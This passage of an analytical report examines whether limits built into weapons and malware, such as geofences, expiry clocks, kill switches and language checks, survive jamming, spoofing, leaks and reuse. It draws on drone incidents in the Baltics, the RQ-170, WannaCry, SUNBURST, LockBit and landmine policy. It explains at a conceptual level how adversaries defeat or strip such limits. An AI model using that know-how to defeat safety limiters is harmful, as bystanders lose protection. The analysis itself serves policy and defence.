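These cases are only the ones that somebody noticed. Fast16, which falsified simulations of explosives, stayed undocumented for more than twenty years (The Hacker News, 2026), so no survey of how cyber weapons behave could include it during that time.

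Missing cases like this can make overruns look much more common than they are. Suppose that states have released 100 destructive programs, of which 90 stayed within their limits and ten did not, and that outsiders discover a tenth of the first group and nine-tenths of the second. The public record would then contain nine of each. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that half of all such programs overrun their limits, when the true share is one in ten.

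The error could also go the other way. People noticed when Code Red's probes crashed printers, but a program that slightly changes the results of a calculation could harm a bystander for years, and the bystander would probably blame the software or the input data. Overruns of that kind would also be missing from the record, and nobody can estimate how many there are.

Early stops are even harder to count. An operator whose payload never ran has no reason to disclose it, and the intended victim may not know there was anything to find. ZionSiphon is an exception because a copy appeared on VirusTotal, a public virus-scanning site, where researchers could analyze it.

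## Can an adversary defeat a limiter or turn it against its owner?

Anyone who obtains a copy of an attack program can study its limiters and look for ways to trigger or disable them. A captured weapon is similarly vulnerable, but an enemy doesn't always need to capture one. Most limiters depend on something the enemy can reach from outside, such as a satellite signal, a clock, the appearance of a target or a radio link. An enemy who falsifies or blocks that input can make the weapon or program stop early, which saves the target, or continue past its limits, which may endanger someone else.

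### Position

Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*, Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology said Russia protects important sites with a network of small jammers that each cover a radius of about 25 kilometres. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, roughly 800 times farther away than a jammer at 25 kilometres. Since signal strength falls with the square of distance, each watt from the jammer arrives roughly 650,000 times stronger than a watt from the satellite.

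If an enemy jams the positioning signal, the geofence's rule for a missing position determines whether the weapon stops early or can leave the permitted area. An enemy who spoofs the signal can choose between these outcomes, using a false position outside the area to stop the weapon early or one inside it to let the weapon continue past the boundary.

Russia may have used drone manufacturers' geofences as an air defence. From 2016, navigation receivers near the Kremlin often showed their location as Vnukovo airport, about 30 kilometres away. Many consumer drones were programmed not to fly near airports, so the research group C4ADS suggested in 2019 that this spoofing protected Russian leaders from drones. It also misled taxi drivers nearby.

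Authenticated signals are one defence. US military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, and since 2025 Europe's Galileo system has let civilian receivers check that navigation data comes from its satellites. Authentication exposes forged messages but does not stop jamming, and an adversary may still be able to rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay.

A weapon can also check its satellite position against its own instruments. BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), which relays reporting by the BBC's Russian service, gives the example of a drone whose satellite receiver places it at Tver while its instruments place it near Pskov, hundreds of kilometres away. The drone rejects the satellite signal and continues on inertial navigation.

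Smaller position errors introduced by a spoofer are harder to detect. Inertial estimates drift, so the cross-check has to tolerate errors of the same size. With an accelerometer bias of 0.001 g, the drift reaches about seven kilometres after twenty minutes. The cross-check therefore limits how far a spoofer can move the weapon but does not prevent spoofing. Matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground avoids the drift, but it works poorly over open water, thick cloud or fresh snow.

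### Stray drones in Finland, the Baltic states and Poland

Ukraine's attacks on Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic have shown that long-range drones can stray into another country when they lose their position. The clearest published finding comes from Finland, where four Ukrainian drones came down in March and April 2026. *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (Lehto, 2026) reported the investigation's result in September. Police and border guards concluded that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course, and that nobody had aimed them at Finland.

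A drone with no position fix can hold its heading perfectly and still drift sideways in the wind. A crosswind of 10 m/s carries it 36 kilometres in an hour.

Each drone carried a few kilograms of explosives, according to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026). One exploded when it hit trees, and the authorities destroyed the other three in controlled explosions. It isn't publicly known whether the drones had a geofence or a self-destruct mechanism. If they had either, it didn't keep live explosives out of Finland. The investigators could trace the routes over the Gulf but not back to the launch sites, because Ukraine doesn't share that information.

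Estonia's investigation of an earlier drone, which crashed in a field in August 2025, was less conclusive. Within days of the crash, an Estonian official said that Russian signal disruption had probably diverted the drone, according to TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia* (2025). Investigators found evidence that the drone was Ukrainian and no sign that Estonia was the target. According to ComplexDiscovery, they could not establish its exact route or whose actions had brought it there. Prosecutors closed the case in December 2025 because getting further evidence would have required Russia's help.

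For most other Baltic cases, the cause is an official's or analyst's best guess:

- Drones crashed in all three Baltic states between 23 and 25 March 2026, one of them into the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant. OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026) calls Russian electronic warfare the likely cause. The commander of Estonia's forces also said it had probably had some effect, according to ERR News' *EDF commander*.
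- A Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May. Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) mentions heavy Russian spoofing and jamming at the time, which describes the conditions without establishing why the drone was there.
- Latvia confirmed that a drone shot down on 14 August was Ukrainian. Its explanation in Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) was that Russian electronic warfare had "most likely" affected it.

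Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said investigations had proved that Russia was deliberately diverting the drones, according to Ukrinform's *Drone incidents in Latvia caused by Russian EW, Ukraine’s FM Sybiha says*. Newswav's *Europe’s risk from Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Lithuania's foreign minister also called the diversion deliberate.

The public evidence for this is thin. Finland blamed jamming, which deprives a drone of its position but can't steer it to a chosen country. That would take spoofing, and even spoofing meant only to protect a port could accidentally send a drone across a border. The head of Estonian military intelligence said in 2025 that the jamming shields Russian infrastructure and isn't aimed at Estonia or NATO. Marek Kohv, an Estonian security analyst quoted by BB.LV, observed that some of the drones landed in random places. BB.LV also suggests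 that other drones may have strayed east and fallen in uninhabited parts of Russia, where nobody reported them. If so, the known cases overstate how consistently the drones were diverted west.

Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, and investigators found debris at 24 sites, according to European Pravda's *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025* (2026). Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports that the chief of Belarus's general staff blamed jamming by Russia and Ukraine, while the foreign ministers of Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine accused Russia of acting deliberately. Russia said it had not planned to hit any targets in Poland, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

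The number of drones doesn't settle the dispute. So many separate malfunctions in one night would be an extraordinary coincidence, but jamming could have misdirected every drone on the same route at once. Some of the damage came from a missile that hit a house after being fired by an F-35 sent to intercept the drones, according to Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026).

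Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted incidents from the start of 2025 to May 2026, involving drones of Russian, Ukrainian and unclear origin. Incidents have continued since. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace in a single night in November. If Ukraine launches 400 drones, only 1% need to stray into the Baltic states for four to cross the border. Even a few stray drones can do serious political damage to a friendly government. Latvia's coalition collapsed in May amid arguments over its handling of stray drones, according to DW.

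### The RQ-170

Iran announced on 4 December 2011 that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone. It later showed the aircraft, largely intact, on television. The two governments have never agreed on how Iran got it.

An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed a drone's communications link, which put it on autopilot, and then sent it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. On this account, the drone's rule for a lost link made it vulnerable, because an aircraft that flies home by satellite navigation will land wherever false signals place its home.

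US officials said that the operators had lost control of the drone and blamed a malfunction. Sceptics of the Iranian account also point out that military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge, and that the drone probably had inertial navigation. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and other researchers at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small civilian helicopter drone and made it descend. The test showed that spoofing works against an unencrypted receiver, but not that it would have worked against the RQ-170.

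Iran certainly has the drone, but how it got the drone remains unproven, and neither government has published flight data that would settle the question. Iran had a reason to exaggerate its skill, and the United States had a reason to deny a weakness in its drones. The intact airframe fits a spoofed landing, but it could also fit a malfunction that left the aircraft gliding.

### The clock

A weapon can keep time on its own. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than two seconds a day, or about ten minutes a year, which is accurate enough for almost any expiry date. An adversary can interfere mainly when the designer takes the time from a satellite signal, because jamming or spoofing that signal can then disrupt both the geofence and the expiry date.

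Attack software usually has to read the infected machine's clock, which the victim controls. The victim can stop the program early by setting the clock past the expiry date, as a Stuxnet victim could have done. This is more useful in a laboratory than in a working plant, where a date several years ahead would cause trouble with security certificates and maintenance records. Setting the clock back keeps an expired program running. Machines with wrong dates probably restarted Code Red in this way by accident.

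Using several clocks helps if different people control them. Suppose a program takes the middle reading of three clocks, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The middle reading can be badly wrong only if at least two clocks are, which happens about 0.03% of the time. But a victim who controls all three can change them together, so the 0.03% figure doesn't apply.

A more cautious rule stops the program as soon as any clock passes the expiry date. This prevents an overrun as long as one clock is correct, but a single fast clock can stop the program early. The program can also store the latest date it has read and stop if the clock goes backwards, which makes it harder to keep it running by resetting the date.

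### Target features

A target can hide the features a weapon looks for. Serbian air-defence crews kept their radars off for much of the 1999 Kosovo war, which left radar-seeking missiles with little to follow. A weapon with a strict check stops early when it finds no signal, but the defender also has to do without radar.

An adversary can instead use decoys that imitate the features a limiter checks for. A missile fired at an inflatable tank in an empty field is wasted but harms nobody. A real military radar beside a school is much worse, because a weapon that recognises only the signal will dive at the correct antenna and may kill people in the school. Adding a second sensor, such as a camera, makes a decoy harder to build, but it doesn't help when a real radar is placed near civilians.

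A defender can also cause an overrun without faking anything. On 7 May 2026 Ukrainian drones entered Latvia, and four empty tanks at an oil depot in Rēzekne were damaged. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) reports that Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian forces' centre for unmanned systems, suggested that target-seeking software might have chosen the tanks because they resembled targets in Russia. If he is right, interference moved the drones to the wrong country, and the target check then worked more or less as designed.

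Nobody has confirmed Kairišs's suggestion, which he based partly on both drones having hit the same point. Accounts differ on whether both reached the depot. The first official report, the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace*, said that searchers had found debris there and were still looking for the second drone's crash site. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) also describes only one drone hitting a tank. A single hit would be weaker evidence of target-seeking, since a stray drone could hit something as large as an oil depot by chance. If Kairišs is right, a position check before the final dive might have prevented the strike, provided the drone could tell that its position was unreliable.

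In software, defenders can fake the features that make a program leave a machine alone. During the NotPetya attack, administrators could protect a computer by creating the marker file the program checked for, but they had to do so in time and on each machine they wanted to protect. Morris had feared this kind of countermeasure when he wrote his worm.

Even with environmental keying, a victim can stop the payload without understanding it, by changing one of the features that make up the key.

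### The radio link

Kill switches and dead-man switches fail in opposite ways when somebody interferes with the link.

| Limiter | Adversary blocks the signal | Adversary forges the signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Kill switch** | Overrun, because the stop order never arrives | Early stop |
| **Dead-man switch** | Early stop | Overrun, because the system continues without its operator's permission |

Authentication deals with most of the last column, though it doesn't prevent jamming. The operator and the weapon share a secret key, which the operator uses to attach a code to every message. Someone who guesses a 64-bit code has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right. Messages also need a counter or a timestamp so that an adversary can't record a genuine order and transmit it again later.

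SUNBURST's operators had not protected its stop in this way. SUNBURST was a back door in updates to Orion, network-management software made by the American company SolarWinds. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers installed an affected update. The program looked up an internet name to reach its operators, and if the lookup returned an address in certain ranges, it shut down permanently. The operators probably wanted to avoid networks where somebody might discover it.

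In December 2020 FireEye, the security firm that had exposed the operation, worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to take over the domain name and return an address that triggered the shutdown. This let defenders use a limiter that had protected the attackers' secrecy as a kill switch. But FireEye warned that the attackers had already installed other back doors in the networks it had investigated, and the shutdown didn't affect those. The White House later said that nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had been compromised. The kill switch was most useful to the thousands of other customers, whose copies of the original back door the attackers might still have used.

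Police had to supply the limiter themselves for Emotet, a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. The US Justice Department reported more than 1.6 million infections between April 2020 and January 2021. In January 2021, police from several countries seized Emotet's servers. German police then used its own update channel to send the infected machines a replacement file. The file cut the machines off from the criminals and in effect gave Emotet an expiry date of 25 April, when the file would remove it.

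The three-month delay gave owners time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed, which the police file did not remove. By November 2021, criminals had rebuilt Emotet using computers infected with another program, TrickBot. The police had stopped the existing copies but could not prevent criminals from releasing new ones.

A stop that outsiders can trigger protects bystanders even if the operator is hostile, careless or gone. It also lets the intended victim end the attack. If one victim's analysts find a shared kill switch, they can stop the program on every machine that receives the signal, including the operator's most valuable targets. Requiring a secret key to trigger the stop prevents this, but bystanders then have to rely on an operator who may have no interest in helping them.

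The same problem would arise if missiles turned away from any building that transmitted a standard hospital signal. Hospitals would be safer until an army put the transmitters on its ammunition depots. This would be harder if a trusted authority had to sign the signals, but the authority would have to stop armies from moving the transmitters.

### The dead-man dilemma

Even if authentication is perfect, the designer must still decide what the weapon does when it receives no signal. Jamming disables a weapon designed to stop in that case, and leaves the operator unable to control one designed to continue.

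Suppose an army launches 100 supervised weapons, and operators would call off 3% of the attacks at the last minute because of something they see. Ordinary radio trouble cuts off five of the weapons from their operators, but an enemy jammer cuts off 80.

- If silence means stop, the army loses five weapons to ordinary radio trouble and 80 to jamming.
- If silence means continue, ordinary trouble leads to an average of 0.15 strikes that an operator would have called off. Jamming raises this to 2.4.

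The rule also affects how often the enemy will jam. If a weapon stops when it loses its link, jamming is an excellent defence, so a 5% failure rate in peacetime trials is little help in predicting the rate in war. If it continues, the enemy has less reason to jam, but people near the target bear the risk whenever the link fails. Both rules are in use. BB.LV reports that some drones crash at once when they lose contact with their operator, sometimes by self-destructing, while others fly on autonomously until they leave the jammed area.

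A designer can ease the dilemma by giving permission a time limit. An operator might approve a particular target for five minutes, after which the weapon needs a new signed message. Two minutes of jamming then won't stop the weapon, and during an hour of jamming it will run unsupervised for at most five minutes before it stops. The enemy can still stop the weapon by jamming for long enough, and a bus can still arrive at the target during the five minutes, when jamming could keep the operator from calling off the attack.

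Another compromise is for the weapon to fall back on a geofence when it loses its radio link, but an enemy who jams the link will often jam satellite navigation too, so the geofence may lose its position data at the same moment. Both armies in Ukraine use short-range drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't block. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break, so it doesn't help a munition that has to travel hundreds of kilometres.

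### Is a geofence easier to protect than a judgement?

A geofence only has to establish where the weapon is, so it seems much easier to protect than a system that assesses whether a target is lawful. Such a system may have to recognise the object, detect nearby civilians and estimate the likely harm to them.

Engineers can prove that a unit like NASA's Safeguard checks a boundary correctly, although showing another government that the unit is in the weapon is a different problem. Nobody has a comparable proof for a judgement about civilians. An adversary can interfere with that judgement in many more ways than with a boundary check, by disguising soldiers, moving equipment or altering the weapon's view of the scene.

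A single jammer can deprive every weapon within range of its position input, whereas a decoy usually draws one weapon at a time. The drones that reached Finland could end up in the wrong country without any complicated error.

How well the claim holds up depends largely on flight time. A missile that flies for only a minute can use inertial navigation alone, which leaves no external signal to spoof. A munition that loiters for hours needs an external source of position data, and its geofence can be no more secure than that source.

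The two limiters also protect against different mistakes. A geofence can keep a weapon out of a neighbouring country, but it can't stop the weapon from hitting an ambulance instead of an ammunition truck inside the permitted area. If a commander relies on the fence because it is easier to secure, whoever draws it has to make the harder judgement about what may be attacked inside it.

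## What happens to the limits when others reuse the software?

Someone who obtains a copy of the software can change or remove its limiters, such as an expiry date, whereas an enemy who jams or spoofs a signal leaves them intact. Another attacker might take only the *exploit* (the code that uses a flaw to break into a machine) or only the technique, and write the rest from scratch. The new program would then have the original limits only if the attacker chose to include them.

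Copying also reduces the work of removing limits. An army that wants to reuse 1,000 expired mines has to repair each one, but someone who removes the limit from one program can copy the altered version and give it to people who couldn't have removed the limit themselves.

### WannaCry's kill switch

The WannaCry ransomware, which encrypted victims' files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin, combined another organisation's exploit with a limiter of its own. The exploit, EternalBlue, allegedly came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Shadow Brokers stole and leaked it, according to Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security firm Sophos. Any restrictions the NSA had placed on where its own staff could use EternalBlue would not have applied to anyone else.

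The WannaCry attack began on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including some in Britain's National Health Service. It spread from machine to machine without anyone having to open a file. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the victims had not installed it.

Each copy tried to connect to a web domain with a long, meaningless name before it spread or encrypted anything, and stopped if the connection succeeded. At first nobody owned the domain, so the connections failed and the attack continued. Two British researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins, registered it that same day, which stopped every copy that could reach it. Copies on networks without internet access would have carried on.

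The malware's developers have never explained the check. They may have wanted a way to call off the attack, but Mackenzie thinks they more likely wanted to hide from analysts. Some systems for testing malware answer every connection request, so a reply from a domain that didn't exist would have shown that the program was being tested. The switch required no secret key, so Hutchins and Hankins could use it.

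Kryptos Logic, which ran the kill-switch domain, reported in *WannaCry* (2017) that about 727,000 internet addresses probably belonging to victims contacted it in roughly two weeks. Many addresses made hundreds to tens of thousands of requests a day, which the company took as a sign that several infected machines shared an address and that the worm kept reinfecting them. The kill switch stopped the program but did not fix the flaw that had let it in.

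### Variants without a working switch

New versions of WannaCry appeared within days. The researcher Matt Suiche registered the domain that one of them used, which stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading it (msuiche, *WannaCry*). On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported another version with a different domain, which the company registered and which was soon receiving about one connection a second. The kill switch still worked in both versions, but defenders had to find and register a new domain each time.

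A third version of WannaCry had no working kill switch. The security firm Kaspersky found it on VirusTotal on 14 May, before anyone had seen it spread. Its ransom payload was damaged and encrypted nothing. By late 2018, this file accounted for 29% of the WannaCry attacks that Sophos's products blocked.

Sophos blocked 5.1 million WannaCry attacks in the last three months of 2018, involving 12,481 different files. The original WannaCry file turned up only 40 times, possibly because people were testing it. Mackenzie's team obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8% of the detections. None had a working kill switch, and all had a damaged ransom payload. Mackenzie thought someone other than WannaCry's creators had probably made these changes.

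A few unlimited copies are enough to produce this result. Suppose that 1,000 machines are infected, and on 999 of them a working kill switch stops the copy from spreading. The copy on the last machine has no kill switch, and every copy without one infects two more machines a week. The number of unlimited copies triples every week, so after seven weeks there are 3^7, or 2,187, which is more than twice the number of copies with a kill switch.

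The damaged payload probably helped too, because people notice and remove a program that encrypts their files, while a copy that only spreads can go unnoticed for years. WannaCry also skips machines that already have it, so the broken versions kept the dangerous one out of some vulnerable computers. This was luck, since a version with a working payload and no kill switch would have spread just as easily, at least until its victims noticed.

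The original hadn't disappeared either. Hankins said that the kill switch prevented about 60 million ransomware "detonations" in June 2019. That is compatible with Sophos's 40 sightings, because a copy with a working kill switch stops before it attacks, so Sophos's customers would rarely encounter it. But the 60 million can't be a count of computers, and it may be too high if some altered copies contacted the domain and ran anyway. Mackenzie estimates that potentially thousands of machines have the original and considers the domain the only thing preventing a second outbreak. Somebody therefore has to keep the domain registered and online for as long as those machines exist.

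WannaCry is still circulating. It was the most common ransomware family listed by name in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*, accounting for 7.14% of the 71,860 users attacked by ransomware, or about 5,100. Its share was up from 5.87% in the previous quarter, according to *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics*. Both figures come from attacks that Kaspersky's products blocked, so they are only indirect evidence that infected machines survive, and they don't distinguish the original WannaCry from its variants.

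### Ransomware that spared Russian speakers

Some criminals build in a limit to protect people near home. In 2022, Trend Micro's *LockBit Ransomware Group Augments Its Latest Variant, LockBit 3.0, With BlackMatter Capabilities* reported that the ransomware checked a machine's display language and left the machine alone if the language was Russian, Belarusian, Kazakh or one of several others, most of them from former Soviet republics. MITRE's *LockBit 3.0*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, also lists the language check. The check is the reverse of a target-fingerprint check, since a match stops the program.

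LockBit's builder, the tool that produces new copies of the ransomware, leaked in 2022. Rival criminals apparently used it against companies in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to Kaspersky's *Using the LockBit builder to generate targeted ransomware*. The attacks broke what Kaspersky calls the LockBit group's "number one rule", and the group's operators said on the dark web that they were not involved.

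The attacks on Russia continued for years. A criminal group called DarkGaboon used the leaked version against Russian organisations in 2025, according to The Record's *New hacker group uses LockBit ransomware variant to target Russian companies*. Its targets since 2023 have included banks, shops and public services. Its members write fluent Russian, so they may be the kind of people the original rule was meant to protect. Bearlyfy, a pro-Ukrainian group, carried out more than 70 attacks on Russian companies in about a year, according to Antoniuk's *Pro-Ukraine hacker group Bearlyfy targets Russian companies with custom ransomware*. Its earlier attacks relied heavily on leaked code from LockBit and another ransomware program, Babuk.

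These reports identify the ransomware and the victims but don't discuss the language check. A Russian company might have some computers set to English, which the check would not have spared. But a working check would have protected most machines in a Russian bank, so the attackers probably weren't using it.

A similar case before LockBit involved Conti, another ransomware group. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Conti threatened Russia's opponents, and a Ukrainian hacker responded by leaking the group's software. Within about two months, attackers had used it on several Russian companies, according to TechRadar's *Leaked Conti ransomware used to attack Russian targets*.

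Leaked tools may matter less once a group has the skill to replace them. Some pro-Ukrainian groups have switched from LockBit and Babuk to writing their own ransomware, according to The Record's *New pro-Ukraine hacker group targets Russian companies with custom ransomware*. The Russian security firm F6 attributes the switch partly to weaknesses in the leaked programs and partly to the groups' reluctance to depend on software with Russian roots.

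### An iPhone exploit kit with three users

A limit can also disappear when a tool changes hands without a major leak. In March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that Google had seen three users deploy during 2025.

A customer of a surveillance company used the kit first, in highly targeted operations. That summer, a suspected Russian spying group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites, but delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one location. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites. They delivered it to anyone who visited on an iPhone, wherever they were, and used it to steal cryptocurrency.

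The restriction to one location was a choice of targets, and the next users chose different ones. Google doesn't know how the kit passed from one user to the next but suspects an active second-hand market. The kit has since spread further. According to Kaspersky, researchers found in May 2026 that someone had tampered with a popular software package so that it added Coruna to web applications built with it.

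### DJI ends its no-fly zones

The maker of a product can drop a limiter too. The Chinese company DJI introduced geofencing in its consumer drones in 2013 as a voluntary safety feature. DJI (2025) announced that it was replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with warning zones from 13 January 2025. The drone's app now alerts the operator, who is responsible for staying out. DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

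DJI reasons that national regulators now publish their own maps and enforce their own rules. Newer drones can also broadcast an identification signal, which makes offenders easier to find. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* points out that the FAA had only required a warning. An airport or prison that counted on the geofence was therefore relying on one company's policy.

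Operators receive the new zones through the flight app, so two identical drones can have different limits if only one operator has installed the update. The change also affects the use of geofences as an air defence, because where it applies, a false position at an airport, like those that receivers picked up near the Kremlin, should now produce only a warning.

### Is reuse part of the damage?

Bellovin, Landau and Lin argue that attackers can aim cyber weapons precisely, but they also count reuse by others among the harms an attacker should try to prevent. They distinguish the damage a weapon does directly from the damage someone else later does with the same weapon or a similar one, and they consider the later damage a particular concern when an attack is the first of its kind. On this view, a program that checks its target perfectly could still cause a lot of harm by giving other people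 a new exploit.

Others can build on an attack in three ways. The attack can show them that something is practical, as Stuxnet did by using USB drives to reach computers without an internet connection. They can also imitate its specific techniques. IRONGATE, a later program for industrial systems, appears to imitate Stuxnet's techniques, though different people wrote it. Skilled analysts can also take the code apart and reuse it. A handful of researchers at private companies analysed Stuxnet in their spare time, and intelligence agencies should be at least as capable.

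One remedy they propose is to make the code harder to reuse. The part that breaks in can delete itself so that only the payload is left to find, or the attacker can encrypt the payload with a key derived from the target, as in Gauss. Another remedy is to disclose the flaw once the weapon has served its purpose, so that potential victims can protect themselves. The attacker could tell everyone, or tell only friendly parties to keep the flaw usable against others. They acknowledge that disclosure has risks, because attackers study new patches to find the flaw and then attack machines that haven't been patched. Some old machines can't run the repaired software.

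Dave Aitel, a security specialist, disagreed with most of this in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), which responded to a draft of the paper. He objected first that the definition of a cyber weapon mixed spying with destruction, and he asked whether Gauss was a weapon. The distinction matters for policy because a rule written for sabotage could also cover ordinary espionage tools. The published paper uses separate terms for spying and attack, but it still lists data theft among the things a weapon's payload can do.

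Aitel also called reuse "not a real risk". He argued that nobody had built another Stuxnet from the original code and that the leak of a surveillance company's entire source code had led to nothing. He thought it contradictory to say that a precise attack requires so much knowledge of one target and still worry about copies. He doubted that public disclosure reliably makes systems less vulnerable, and he warned that treating published security research as proliferation would invite regulation that could end security conferences. The passages he quoted on that last point are not in the final article.

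WannaCry, which appeared ten months after Aitel's review, is strong evidence against his general claim about reuse, and LockBit and Coruna add to it. These cases are weaker evidence against his point about Stuxnet, because they involved general-purpose tools. A thief has little use for a payload written for one arrangement of centrifuges, but almost anyone can use an exploit that opens millions of Windows computers. This also answers his question about the contradiction, since the most reusable part of an attack program is often the part that gains access, and Stuxnet's strictest limits were in its payload.

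These cases make the remedies look weaker. EternalBlue and LockBit's builder became public through leaks, and hiding the code from victims doesn't stop an insider or a thief who has the original. Disclosure worked somewhat better, though Aitel was right that telling people about a flaw doesn't mean they will fix it. Microsoft's patch protected everyone who installed it, but more than 200,000 computers were still open to attack two months later. Sophos checked a sample of the machines that WannaCry was still attacking and found that none had received any patches in the previous two years.

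### Which limits survive copying?

An unaltered copy keeps its limits, so a cutoff date in the code still helps against accidental spread, as it did with Code Red II. The limits are less reliable against deliberate reuse, because whoever reuses the code may alter it.

| Limit | What keeps it in place | What happens when someone reuses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Date, counter, or list of countries or languages in the code | The code itself | It lasts only if the new user wants it |
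| Kill switch that depends on a web domain | The code and the domain's owner | It works only in copies that still obey it |
| Payload that is unreadable without the target's features | Information about the target | It holds until somebody guesses or obtains the features |
| Essential part or decryption key held elsewhere | The holder's secrecy | It holds until the part or key leaks |
| Physical part that wears out | The part's limited life | It holds until somebody repairs that particular weapon |

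The limiters in the first two rows are instructions to stop, which whoever controls a copy can remove. The next two withhold something the program needs to work. A program that contains its whole payload and only checks for the operator's signature on an order belongs with the first two, however strong the signature is, because whoever controls a copy can remove that check too. If the operator's message instead supplies the key that decrypts the payload, a stolen copy is useless without that key.

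A single leak of a secret key compromises every copy of the software that uses it, so everyone with access has to keep the key secret. If 20 people have access and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% in one year and 63% over five.

Environmental keying has a different weakness because the intended victim has the information that unlocks the payload. Bellovin, Landau and Lin expect victims to be among those who turn a weapon against others, so keying gives the least protection against people with a strong motive to reuse the weapon. It also doesn't protect an exploit that the attacker leaves unencrypted. Once anyone decrypts the payload and publishes it, others can reuse it without the key.

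Software has no battery that will eventually run down and disable it. Exploits become less useful as people install patches, but each owner decides when to patch their own machine. Coruna works only on iPhone software versions up to December 2023, yet two years later criminals still found enough outdated phones to make it worth using.

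## Do operators keep limits that cost them effectiveness?

Like people who steal or copy a program, its original operator may have a reason to loosen its limits. A limiter that protects bystanders can also prevent the operator from hitting a target. The simplest example is a limit on how long a mine stays live.

### Thirty days or 120

Suppose an army mines a road that enemy vehicles use at random, on average 0.05 times a day, or once every 20 days. The chance that at least one arrives within *T* days is

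1 − e^(−0.05 × *T*)

The army's chance is about 78% for 30 days and 99.8% for 120 days. The extra 90 days add 22 percentage points and expose people who live nearby for up to four times as long.

The actual increase depends on whether the enemy comes, because a mine explodes only once. If the first enemy vehicle always sets it off and nobody else does, the mine is live for an average of 15.5 days under the shorter limit and 20 under the longer one. Most of the extra danger falls on roads that the enemy never uses. An army rarely knows in advance which roads those are, but it can learn from how long a road goes without an enemy vehicle. If the army starts with even odds that the enemy has abandoned a road, the chance that the enemy still uses it falls to 18% after 30 days without a vehicle. After 120 days it is about 0.25%, so a mine that is still live then threatens almost nobody but bystanders.

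Operators have more reason to choose the longer limit when targets are rare. If a vehicle came every other day on average, the chance of at least one coming within ten days would be 99.3%, and an operator wouldn't need 120. If one came every 200 days, the chance would be 14% with the shorter limit and 45% with the longer one. An operator is also more likely to choose the longer limit if laying new mines is expensive or dangerous, or if it doesn't expect to be there later to deal with the old ones.

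### Limits that help the operator

Many limits also help the operator. In attack software, they mainly help keep the program secret, because a program that damages only its target gives nobody else a reason to look for it. The early version of Stuxnet, which copied itself only through Siemens project files, went unrecognised for years.

Armies also have to cross ground they have mined. When US units drove into unrecorded Gator minefields in 1991, the mines' self-destruct timers were their main protection.

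A limit can also make a weapon easier to defend in public. President Biden approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine in November 2024, reversing his own administration's policy. US officials argued that the mines would help slow Russian advances (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin added that they would expire by themselves, which made them safer than the mines Ukraine was making. Governments that fear escalation have a similar interest in limits on range, because a missile that can't reach an opponent's capital is less likely to widen a war.

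These interests are limited. A commander whose troops will cross a minefield on Friday cares whether the timers have worked by then, but may never see the few mines in every hundred whose timers failed, which matter to farmers who return a year later.

### US policy on mines

The United States has rewritten its landmine policy several times, and the revisions show which limits it was willing to drop.

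The Obama administration barred US forces from using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. President Trump cancelled that rule in 2020 because it could put US forces at "a severe disadvantage", according to the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary*. The new policy let combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region, approve mines in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances". *Trump Administration Authorizes US Military Use of Nonpersistent Landmines* (2020) reports that an official, when asked what those were, answered that "war is exceptional", which would mean the condition excluded very little. But the Department of Defense continued to prohibit "persistent" mines, meaning those without self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

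Biden tightened the landmine rules again in June 2022, but in 2024 he approved two batches of mines for Ukraine within twelve days. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* criticises the approvals as a retreat from his 2022 policy.

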